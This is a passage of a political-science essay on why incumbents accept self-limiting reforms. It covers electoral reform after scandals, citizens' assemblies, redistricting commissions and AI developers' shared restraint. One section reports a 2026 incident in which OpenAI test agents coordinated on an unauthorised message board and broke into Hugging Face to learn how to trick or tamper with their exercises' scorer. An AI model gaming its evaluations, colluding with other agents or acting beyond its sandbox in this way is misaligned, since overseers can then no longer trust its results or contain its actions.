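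Quebec had almost the same shock as New Zealand. In 1998 the Parti Québécois won a majority of seats with fewer votes than the Liberals, whose supporters were concentrated around Montreal. The Liberals returned to power in 2003 and wrote a reform bill themselves. It divided 50 proportional seats among small districts of one to three seats each, which would have corrected the bias against the Liberals while keeping small parties weak. Most speakers at the public hearings wanted the seats shared across the whole province. The committee could not agree on a plan, and the government dropped the reform.

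In Britain, the Labour Party promised a referendum on the electoral system before it won the 1997 election. Prime Minister Tony Blair appointed a commission, but most of its members had party backgrounds and Blair watched its work closely. It produced a complicated compromise that few people were enthusiastic about. Labour broke its promise and did not suffer for it, unlike Labour in New Zealand, where campaigners spent six years reminding the press and public of their own country's commission report.

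The 2009 scandal over British MPs' expenses was a much bigger shock, but it had little effect on how Britain votes. Renwick, Lamb and Numan (2011), in *The expenses scandal and the politics of electoral reform*, found that it changed the debate on some reforms but not others. They concluded that a scandal is more likely to bring reform if people see it as harming their daily lives, if they can easily understand how the reform would prevent a repeat, and if the reform does not seriously hurt politicians' own interests. Unlike a new voting system, an independent body to control expenses could stop MPs from making improper claims, and Parliament created one, as openDemocracy's *From the expenses scandal to AV* records.

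Britain held a referendum on a new electoral system in 2011 only because the Conservatives needed the Liberal Democrats to form a government. The proposal was the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. The Liberal Democrats' leader, Nick Clegg, had earlier called it a "miserable little compromise". Voters rejected it by 68% to 32%.

| Shock | Proposal | Way past the incumbents | Result |
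|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, elections of 1978 and 1981, then economic slump | Royal Commission's system | Referendum | Reform in 1993 |
| Italy, corruption investigations from 1992 | Campaigners' change to the Senate law | Referendum | Reform in 1993 |
| Japan, scandals from 1988 | Mixed system, close to that of 1991 | Split in the governing party | Reform in 1994 |
| Quebec, election of 1998 | Government's own bill | None | No reform |
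| Britain, expenses scandal of 2009 | Alternative vote, a coalition compromise | Referendum | Voters rejected it |

A referendum helped reformers in New Zealand and Italy but not in Britain, where even supporters of the proposal disliked it. The successes also depended on luck, such as Lange's answer and the LDP's split. There are too few cases to show which condition matters most.

### What larger samples show

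Nunez Lopez and Jacobs (2016) compared 16 West European countries between 1975 and 2005. There were 23 reforms that made elections more or less proportional, roughly one per country every 22 years. They tested factors that might encourage reform and barriers that might stop it. Procedural barriers explained the likelihood of reform better than most of the encouraging factors did.

*Take note, Justin Trudeau* (Jacobs and Núñez, 2016) argues that reform is less likely where the constitution is hard to change. Reform is also unlikely if a government combines parties that have just won power with parties that held it before, because the two groups want different changes to the rules. A court ruling can prompt reform without a shock. Germany's Constitutional Court demanded a change to the allocation of seats in 2008, and Italy's struck down the large seat bonus in 2013.

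The sample leaves out New Zealand and Japan, and most of its reforms were probably smaller than theirs. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a big enough scandal will overturn any rule. It fits New Zealand fairly well, where the law let a simple majority of voters make a change that would otherwise have needed three quarters of Parliament.

*Electoral volatility and the dynamics of electoral reform* (2017), by Núñez, Simón and Pilet, studied a different kind of shock, electoral volatility, in 25 European countries between 1945 and 2012. Volatility measures the share of votes that moves between parties from one election to the next. The usual method adds up every party's gain or loss and divides by two. If two old parties fall from 50% to 40% each and a new party wins 20%, volatility is 20 points, all of it due to the new party.

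Electoral volatility from new parties was the strongest explanation of reforms that changed how easily new parties could enter parliament, and it mostly led to rules that made entry harder. Incumbents often respond to a shock by protecting themselves against whoever benefits from it. In 32 parliamentary democracies between 1945 and 2015, ruling parties were more likely to tighten entry rules if small parties were taking voters from them, and more likely to loosen the rules if small parties were hurting their main rival.

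A shock alone is therefore a poor predictor of self-limiting reform. It makes some change more likely, but incumbents who still control the drafting can use that change to strengthen their position. Quebec's leaders kept control of the drafting, whereas New Zealand's lost it to an independent commission and a referendum.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Accidents can prompt industries as well as parliaments to act. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, for example, American nuclear operators created a joint safety body. In ECPS's interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that corporate scandals draw attention to subjects usually left to business lobbyists. He says they lead to regulation only if someone has a convincing account of who is to blame and the political skill to use it.

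The AI industry's shock came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running difficult hacking exercises with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the exercises. About 700 of them joined the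 attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

The agents gained nothing by it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject them. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 exercises, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on a task that looked impossible.

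OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

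METR took no payment and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned repairs. METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it, unlike Milan's magistrates, who could arrest people and follow the evidence to party leaders. METR has since proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

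### The September calls and the law

A few weeks after METR's investigation appeared, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development, the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Amodei admitted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents, and Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as though the attack had been its own.

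*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay's general argument on 12 September, the day it appeared. The congressional elections were about seven weeks away and legislators were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The attack probably made the executives more worried and regulation more likely, and we can't tell from their statements which influenced them more.

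The attack had not produced any federal statute by early December 2026. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its tests better, restrict internet access, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and slow the growth of capabilities when necessary. These changes are voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse them.

A prepared proposal did exist. The FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, so its sponsors must have written most of it before the admission. Besides the duty to report a loss of control, it includes an emergency power that covers a model's development and internal use. This scope matters because the main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Neither a system of approval before release nor the European Commission's power to withdraw models already on the market would have covered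 it. The emergency power applies only to an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage. To use it, officials would have had to show that the attack could have become far worse.

But supporters of regulation have not united behind this bill as New Zealand's reformers united behind one electoral system. The SAFE and MONITOR proposals now compete with it. They differ on how far the government should control development, and no independent commission has chosen between them.

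The conditions that Renwick, Lamb and Numan identified give a mixed forecast. The attack did not touch most people's lives, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. But people can easily see how outside inspection might have caught agents that OpenAI's own staff first noticed in May. Binding oversight also has a considerable advantage over electoral reform, because legislators would not lose seats as a result. An accident that hurt many people would meet all three conditions.

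The executives' promises may matter more if somebody has a reason to hold them to account. On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would show they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks opposes the slowdown but could still make a broken promise embarrassing, just as New Zealand's National Party could despite opposing electoral reform. Lange's promise was easy to check, though, because he had promised a referendum and none had been held. Anthropic made a similarly checkable promise when it committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access, but Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace that day without naming a limit or a date.

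## Citizens' assemblies and independent commissions: taking the decision away from incumbents

Incumbents' self-interest matters less when somebody else makes the decision. New Zealand's Labour leaders left the question of electoral reform to a Royal Commission, which made a proposal that most of them disliked. Since 2004 several governments have gone further and put such questions to citizens' assemblies.

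### The conflict of interest

Legislators who vote on an electoral system are also voting on their own chances of re-election. Fair Vote Canada, in *An Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, calls this an "unavoidable conflict of interest" and wants politicians to leave the matter to citizens. Thompson (2008), in *Who Should Govern Who Governs?*, suggested that an assembly weigh the options and recommend one, and that voters decide after judging how fairly the assembly worked.

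In the earlier example of five districts, party A won 200 of the 500 votes but four of the five seats. An assembly of 100 people drawn by lot from those voters would contain, on average, 40 who voted for A, 39 for B and 21 for C. A's supporters could not keep plurality rule without votes from other members, and they would have no seats of their own to lose.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies argue that because the members are a cross-section of the public, they should reach the conclusion that other citizens would have reached with the same time and information. Supporters say other voters can therefore trust the recommendation without studying the subject themselves (French 2012, *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*).

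### From a letter in the post to a recommendation

British Columbia's assembly of 2004 became the model for most later ones. *But is it For Real?* (Lang 2007) describes how its members were selected, drawing on the sociologist Amy Lang's 18 months of observation and interviews with about a third of them. The staff wrote to 200 randomly chosen voters in each of the province's 79 electoral districts, and about 7.5% expressed interest. The staff invited 20 people from each district to a meeting, excluded anyone who held elected office or a paid party job, and drew the names of one man and one woman from a hat. No Aboriginal candidate's name came up, so the chair added two Aboriginal members by a further draw, bringing the total to 160.

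The members spent every other weekend from January to March learning about electoral systems from political scientists and discussing these systems in small groups. They then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn they agreed on what they wanted from an electoral system, compared the alternatives and voted. The province paid each member C$150 per meeting day, and the whole process cost C$5.5 million.

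They recommended the single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses. Each district elects several members, and voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a fixed quota of votes wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. Several expert panels had favoured a mixed-member system for Canada, and many politicians disliked STV because it weakens parties' control over their candidates, so the choice is good evidence that the members made up their own minds. The premier had also told his party's legislators to stay away, and Lang saw very little interference.

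Ontario copied the model in 2006. Rose (2007), in *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, reports that 7,033 people replied favourably to more than 120,000 letters, and 103 members were chosen by lot from 1,253 of them. Rose, who ran the teaching, tested the members with four factual questions about electoral systems. The share who could answer at least three went from 9% at the start to 81% afterwards.

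The last step is for the government that convenes the assembly to decide what force the recommendation has. It can promise a referendum, as British Columbia did, or simply receive a report.

### Five bodies, one electoral reform still waiting

| Body | Members | Main electoral recommendation | Who had to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 citizens and a chair | STV | Voters, with 60% in favour and majorities in 60% of districts | 57.7% in 2005; 39% in 2009 |
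| Ontario, 2006–07 | 103 citizens and a chair | Mixed-member proportional system | Voters, under the same double threshold | 37% in 2007 |
| Netherlands, 2006 | About 140 citizens | Keep proportional representation, with a closer link between voters and members | The cabinet | Dismissed in 2008 |
| Ireland, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Keep STV, with at least five seats per district | The government | STV kept, larger districts refused |
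| Yukon, 2024 | 38 citizens | Ranked ballot | The government, after an advisory vote | 56% in favour in 2025; incoming premier opposed |

The threshold decided the result only in British Columbia in 2005, where STV won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. New Zealand had changed its system with a smaller overall majority. The Ontario proposal and British Columbia's second vote would have failed even with a 50% threshold.

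In *When Citizens Decide* (2011), Patrick Fournier and colleagues compare the Canadian and Dutch assemblies and attribute the defeats largely to voters' ignorance. In their surveys, the few people who knew about the assembly or the proposed system were more likely to support the proposal, and their simulation suggested that the proposals would have done much better if everyone had been equally informed. French, reviewing the book, objects that people who already disliked the old system had more reason to learn about the alternatives. If so, informing everyone else might have changed few votes.

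Support for STV in British Columbia fell by almost 19 points between 2005 and 2009, although the proposal came from the same assembly. The assembly's reputation therefore can't explain much of the 2005 result, unless voters had forgotten the assembly by 2009. Memories of two strange elections probably raised support in 2005. In 1996 the New Democratic Party (NDP) had won a majority with fewer votes than the Liberals, and in 2001 the Liberals had won 77 of the 79 seats. Fournier and colleagues concluded that an assembly is a "last resort", useful when most people already agree that there is a problem and politicians have failed to solve it.

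The Dutch assembly's proposal would not go to a referendum. A ministerial order, the *Instellingsbesluit Burgerforum Kiesstelsel* (Staatscourant, 2006), required the members to study electoral systems and report which was most suitable for the lower house. They reported in December 2006, and the cabinet mostly ignored their proposal, according to *How are citizen assemblies perceived and received*, a study of reactions to all three assemblies.

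Ireland's Convention on the Constitution is a useful comparison because the same members considered very different subjects. They recommended allowing same-sex couples to marry, the government agreed to a referendum, and 62% of voters approved the change in May 2015. On the same day, about 73% rejected the Convention's proposal to let younger people stand for president.

The Oireachtas' *Fourth Report of the Constitutional Convention on the Dáil Electoral System* (2014), a debate in the Irish parliament, records the government's reply to the Convention's electoral proposals. Ministers agreed to keep the existing STV system and to create an electoral commission, which began work in 2023. They refused to require at least five seats per district, arguing that districts of three to five seats had served the country well since 1948.

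That refusal protected large parties. The quota under STV is the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. If 100,000 people vote, a candidate needs 25,001 votes in a three-seat district but only 16,667 in a five-seat district. One member of the Convention also raised a practical objection, warning that voters in a very large district might find their representatives less accessible.

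By January 2016 the Irish government had accepted 17% of the Convention's recommendations, rejected 17% and postponed a decision on 41%, according to politicalreform.ie's *Final report card on the government's reactions to the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016). The proposal to let same-sex couples marry was much easier to accept than the one for larger districts because it didn't put any legislator's seat at risk.

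### Why politicians convened them

The people who convened these bodies had usually suffered under the old rules or needed the support of someone who had. British Columbia's Liberals promised an assembly after losing the 1996 election despite receiving more votes than the winning party. Alexander Pechtold, the minister who started the Dutch assembly, came from D66, a small party that had long campaigned for electoral reform. Yukon's Liberals set up the committee that led to its assembly while they were a minority government. They governed through an agreement with the NDP, which held three of the 19 seats (Canadian Press, *Yukon awaits results of election, non-binding plebiscite on electoral reform*, 2025).

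These motives rarely lasted until the assembly reported. The British Columbia Liberals had won a huge majority by the time they had to keep their promise, and Pilon (2010) argues in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* that many of them had by then lost interest in reform. D66 left the Dutch cabinet in the summer of 2006, months before the assembly finished. In Yukon, the Yukon Party won 14 of the 21 seats on the day voters endorsed the ranked ballot. Its leader, Currie Dixon, called the exercise "a waste of money" but said his government would have to take the result into account (*Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly*, 2025).

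British Columbia was different because the government had committed in advance to hold a referendum on any change the assembly recommended. Ministers who disliked the change could no longer stop the vote, but they could still make it harder to win. Premier Gordon Campbell's 60% rule was widely seen as a concession to opponents in his cabinet, and Pilon finds no compelling legal or historical precedent for it. The government also spent only C$800,000 on publicity for the referendum. Two weeks before the vote, about two thirds of people told pollsters they knew little or nothing about STV.

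Scholars disagree about whether this was deliberate. Fournier and two colleagues, including the assembly's research director, Kenneth Carty, doubted that the government had designed the rules to ensure defeat, while Renwick called them "process manipulation". Campbell voluntarily offered a second referendum in 2009, which counts somewhat against the charge. Ontario's case looks more suspicious because its government adopted the same double threshold after it had seen 57.7% support fall short in British Columbia. FairVote's *BC-STV* quotes an Ontario NDP legislator, Michael Prue, who objected that elsewhere in the world "you need 50 per cent plus one".

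### Commissions that voters created

Legislators who draw their own electoral districts can choose which voters they will face. In some American states, citizens can put a law or constitutional amendment on the ballot without legislators' agreement by collecting signatures. Reformers used this power to change how states draw districts.

Arizona's voters created an Independent Redistricting Commission in November 2000. A panel that normally screens candidates for judgeships prepares a list of 25 people. The leaders of the two main parties in each chamber of the legislature each choose one commissioner from the list, and those four commissioners choose a chair who belongs to neither party. The commission's maps take effect without the legislature's approval.

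Arizona's politicians kept fighting the state's independent redistricting commission. In 2011 Governor Jan Brewer removed its chair with the state senate's consent, and the state's supreme court reinstated her. The legislature also sued, arguing that the US Constitution gave it the power to draw congressional districts. The US Supreme Court ruled against the legislature, five to four, in 2015.

California voters rejected a plan to let retired judges draw the district maps in 2005. They approved a citizens' commission for state legislative districts in 2008, with just under 51% of the vote. In 2010 they extended it to congressional districts, with about 61%, and rejected a measure on the same ballot to abolish it.

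The California commission has 14 members: five Democrats, five Republicans and four who belong to neither party. State auditors narrow the applicants to 60, and legislative leaders can strike up to 24 of them. The auditor then draws eight members by lot, and those eight choose the other six. A map needs nine votes, including three from each group, so neither party can impose one.

The old maps had been safe for incumbents. In the five congressional elections from 2002 to 2010, only one of California's 53 seats changed party. Seven sitting members of Congress lost in 2012, the first election under the commission's map. But California also introduced a primary system that year that lets two candidates of the same party meet in the general election, and four of the seven lost to members of their own party.

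Self-interest still played a part in these campaigns. The Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, backed the 2008 measure, and a Republican donor, Charles Munger Jr., paid for much of the 2010 campaign, while Democrats controlled the legislature. The initiative process let people who disliked the old rules change them without first winning power, but it requires money and organisation. In 2002 supporters of electoral reform in British Columbia tried to force a referendum by petition and failed to collect enough signatures. Voters can also take back the power they gave a commission, as Californians did in 2025 when they suspended its congressional map.

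### Public deliberation on AI

In AI, the incumbents who might lose power are companies, and some of them have sponsored public deliberation. Polls show strong demand for regulation, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly gives people time to compare those proposals.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reviews the developers' record. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, advised OpenAI on one of these projects. The main exercises so far, including those that governments and a university organised, are:

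| Exercise | Organiser | What participants did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model | Researchers trained a model on them |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | OpenAI | Ten teams developed ways to consult the public | No consultation on a comparable scale to OpenAI's reach |
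| Community Forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 people each time discussed matters such as chatbots' openness with users and the data they keep | No permanent forum |
| Citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian government | 60 people chosen by lot wrote about their hopes and fears for AI in the EU | A report to European leaders |
| Online deliberation, 2024 | Taiwan's digital ministry | About 450 people discussed fraudulent online advertising | A law later that year |
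| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | University of Edinburgh | 99 people spent a day on skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State of California | Residents gave their priorities online | A report that will "help guide" policy |

None of the organisers had to follow the results. Anthropic's experiment went furthest among the developers, because the public's principles changed how a model behaved, and the model was less biased than the standard version in some areas. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. But as Landemore points out, a small internal team wrote it with a handful of outside experts.

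These exercises also asked how products should behave. A developer can let the public decide how a chatbot should discuss politics or religion without giving anyone the power to inspect it or stop a release. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes grading such arrangements by how much of a decision passes from the company to a democratic process. The developers' exercises would score low, because the companies chose the questions and kept the power to make the final decision.

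The governments' exercises had mixed effects. Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, convened its panel in February 2024, after negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act in December 2023. In Taiwan, the digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who matched the population. The participants supported making online platforms verify their advertisers and pay for losses from fraudulent advertisements. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and label advertisements that use deepfakes. Taiwan's experience shows that public deliberation can help produce binding rules for powerful companies, but the problem was familiar and the minister, Audrey Tang, already wanted to act.

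Engaged California opened to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the ideas with the most support were to hold companies accountable for harm, limit the damage from AI's use of resources, and set rules on where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested mandatory bias tests before a model's release. Because people volunteered instead of being drawn by lot, the results may overrepresent the views of those who already cared about AI.

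Campaigners want the public to have a more permanent role. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies) describes a submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, that asked for a commitment to build public participation into international decisions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments, to help set the pace of development. Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and they judge models against the companies' own risk thresholds.

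### Can citizens judge a technical subject?

Ontario's test results suggest that ordinary people can learn a complicated subject within a few months. But frontier AI is harder to teach, since experts disagree about the risks and some of the evidence is secret. Rose also thought Ontario's assembly worked well partly because few members arrived with firm opinions about electoral systems. Rose could not say how an assembly would handle a subject people had already taken sides on.

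*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on an online forum, replies by dividing the work between citizens and specialists. Citizens are well placed to say how much risk society should accept and to review afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. This division is sensible and would suit the FRONTIER Act. An assembly could debate whether 50 deaths is the right threshold for suspending a model without judging whether a particular model is likely to cause that many.

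French accepts that members can learn, but objects that learning makes them less like everyone else. Most speakers at British Columbia's hearings who wanted change preferred a mixed-member system, but the members chose STV. Some members felt that they now knew far more than the public they were supposed to represent. The proposal then needed approval from voters who had not spent a year on the subject. Fournier and colleagues suggested that members should stay on after their own vote to campaign for their proposal. French doubts that any government would pay for one side of a referendum, and thinks that people who volunteered for such a role would be even less typical.

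Only about one person in 16 agrees to take part in an assembly of this kind, and those who do are not typical of the public. In British Columbia the members were more active in their communities than other people, and 11% of them belonged to visible minorities, compared with 22% of the population. An assembly is still a much better sample of the public than a legislature or a company's board.

### Too slow for AI?

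British Columbia took 32 months from appointing someone to design its assembly to holding the referendum. Ontario took 35 months from the first announcement. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months, so an assembly on either timetable would report too late.

Much of the time went on preparation, and a government could draw up the rules and invitations in advance. British Columbia's members needed about 11 months and Ontario's about eight. Landemore suggests going faster still, in three stages. AI chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, which could produce a draft statement within months. People would then discuss the draft online, and finally national assemblies and a global one would revise or replace it.

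The first stage is quick because it uses the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Meta already run, so the products of the companies under discussion would ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore admits the problem and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Using several models to check each other would help a little, but a few companies would still control all of them. Landemore compares the final document with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, so it might shape later laws but would not be binding.

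The forum post offers a better answer to the problem of speed. An assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance, and officials could then act quickly within them. Elected governments already work this way when they pass emergency laws before a crisis.

### Who sets the question?

Whoever convenes an assembly chooses its subject, who teaches its members and who receives its report. Members of British Columbia's assembly could consider only how votes become seats. Ireland's government had already decided to cut the lower house to 158 members before the Convention discussed the electoral system. The Convention asked for more than 159 members, and the government refused.

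The people who teach an assembly can influence its decision without meaning to. On their first day, British Columbia's members heard Carty describe plurality rule as adversarial and the alternatives as consensual. An observer noticed that members in one discussion group that day were already sympathetic to a less adversarial system. Fournier and colleagues saw no bias in the teaching but found it "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all". In Ontario, 93% of members thought the staff had presented the options fairly, but beginners may not notice a slant.

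British Columbia reduced these risks by having an all-party committee approve the senior staff. A similar arrangement for AI might give developers, their critics and legislators equal say over who teaches the assembly's members. An assembly funded by developers alone has no such protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and for being partly funded by AI companies.

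Some critics think no reform of the procedure would be enough. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that "only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful". The electoral cases partly support this. None of the five assemblies that politicians convened has yet changed an electoral system, while the commissions that voters created in Arizona and California drew maps that legislators could not veto. New Zealand's Royal Commission is an exception, because a government appointed it and voters later adopted its proposal.

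The United States has no national ballot initiative, so voters could not create a federal AI regulator this way. About half of the states allow initiatives, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Californians could set up an independent body with power over developers in their state if its supporters could win a campaign against some of the richest companies in the world and Congress did not override the result.

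## Shared restraint: rivals who each want everyone bound

The heads of several AI companies in California say they want a regulator, so Californians might not have to force one on the state's AI companies. They say each developer would slow down if its rivals had to, but none can risk doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly.

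### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. Their payoffs, which count both profit and safety, are as follows, with A's first:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Both would rather slow down together than race each other, but neither can bring that about alone.

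A promise to slow down leaves these numbers as they are. A law that takes 2 from any developer that races changes them:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Slowing is now better for A whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B slows, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. Both therefore slow down, get 3 each and never pay the penalty. Each would support a law that restricts its own conduct. No earlier explanation predicts this for a firm that expects to keep its lead and faces no threat.

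Racing gains a developer exactly 1 in either column of the first table, so any penalty above 1 deters a developer that is certain to receive it. If inspectors catch only 40% of the developers that race, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8, which is less than the gain, and both developers go back to racing. Inspectors have to catch more than half for a penalty of 2 to deter racing.

Rivals who meet year after year might restrain themselves without a law. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, and races permanently once the other has cheated. A cheat gets a payoff of 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, while developers who both stay honest get 3 every year. Cheating leaves a developer worse off if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's, as nearly any company would. But this works only if developers can see each other cheat, and they train their models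 in secret. It also requires later rounds in which to retaliate, and there may be none if the first company whose AI can improve itself would pull permanently ahead.

### A third firm outside the law

Suppose a third developer, C, works in a country where the law doesn't apply, so only A and B face the penalty of 2. Before any penalty, a developer that slows down while another races gets 0, a lone racer gets 4, and developers that race against each other get 1 each.

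C will race, because the law does not cover it. A and B now get 0 by slowing and −1 by racing, so they slow down. Without the law, all three would have raced and got 1 each, so the law leaves A and B worse off and C racing with no rival. A and B would lobby against it, though they would welcome a law that covered all three.

The result is less bleak if C starts far behind. If C's racing cut A's and B's payoffs from 3 to 2 instead of to 0, they would still prefer the law to an open race. Supporters of a national law therefore have to show that outsiders could not catch up quickly. According to The Deep View, an AI newsletter, Anthropic has argued that a pause would need to be international as well as industry-wide, or one lab would overtake the others. DuPont had the same worry about a purely American limit on CFCs.

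### Why parties can't do this with seats

A parliament has a fixed number of seats, so one party can gain seats only if another loses them. In the example of five districts, party A lost two seats under proportional representation, and B and C gained one each. In the developers' game, the total payoff is 6 if both slow down, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so a rule that restrains everyone can benefit everyone.

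Parties share some interests, such as avoiding an expensive contest in campaign advertising. But the electoral reforms considered so far were about seats, so they offer little evidence on whether rivals will ask for a common limit.

### The nuclear operators

Nuclear power is the closest industrial precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the accident caused a crisis of confidence that threatened the whole industry. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that before the accident, many electricity executives had treated nuclear plants like coal or gas plants, watching their output and leaving the difficult daily work to others.

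The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. They knew the public would not distinguish between careful and careless companies, so another accident at the worst plant could close the best ones. Rees's title refers to this shared danger. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site and grades it.

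INPO has no legal power, but its grades have consequences. Its president used to show every company's results to a room full of chief executives, so those with badly run plants had to face people whose business those plants endangered. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges lower premiums for better-rated plants. Since the 1970s, federal law has also required every reactor operator to help pay for a major accident at any reactor.

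The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, which gives operators another reason to heed INPO. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it wrote to the owner's board blaming senior management, and that pressure soon drove out the company's top executives.

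Rees concludes that self-regulation can be remarkably effective, and calls this form "communitarian regulation". No American power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and well-run plants earned more money, so the record can't be attributed to INPO alone.

Critics thought the regulator had stepped too far back. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collected examples, including an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO also keeps its plant evaluations from the public, which probably makes operators more candid but prevents outsiders from checking its work.

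Two differences made the nuclear operators' agreement easier to reach than one among AI developers would be. Most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a careful operator lost no customers to a careless one. And INPO asked its members to run their plants better, not to build fewer. Developers who agreed to slow down would be restricting what they produce, which competition law generally forbids. When Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down and hoped others would too, the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* named antitrust law as an obstacle to any industry-wide agreement.

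### The employees' letter

The first collective proposal from inside the industry was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

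The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request the same way. One signer, Dean Ball, said that most signers had a temporary slowdown in mind and that progress would still be much faster than it was then (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

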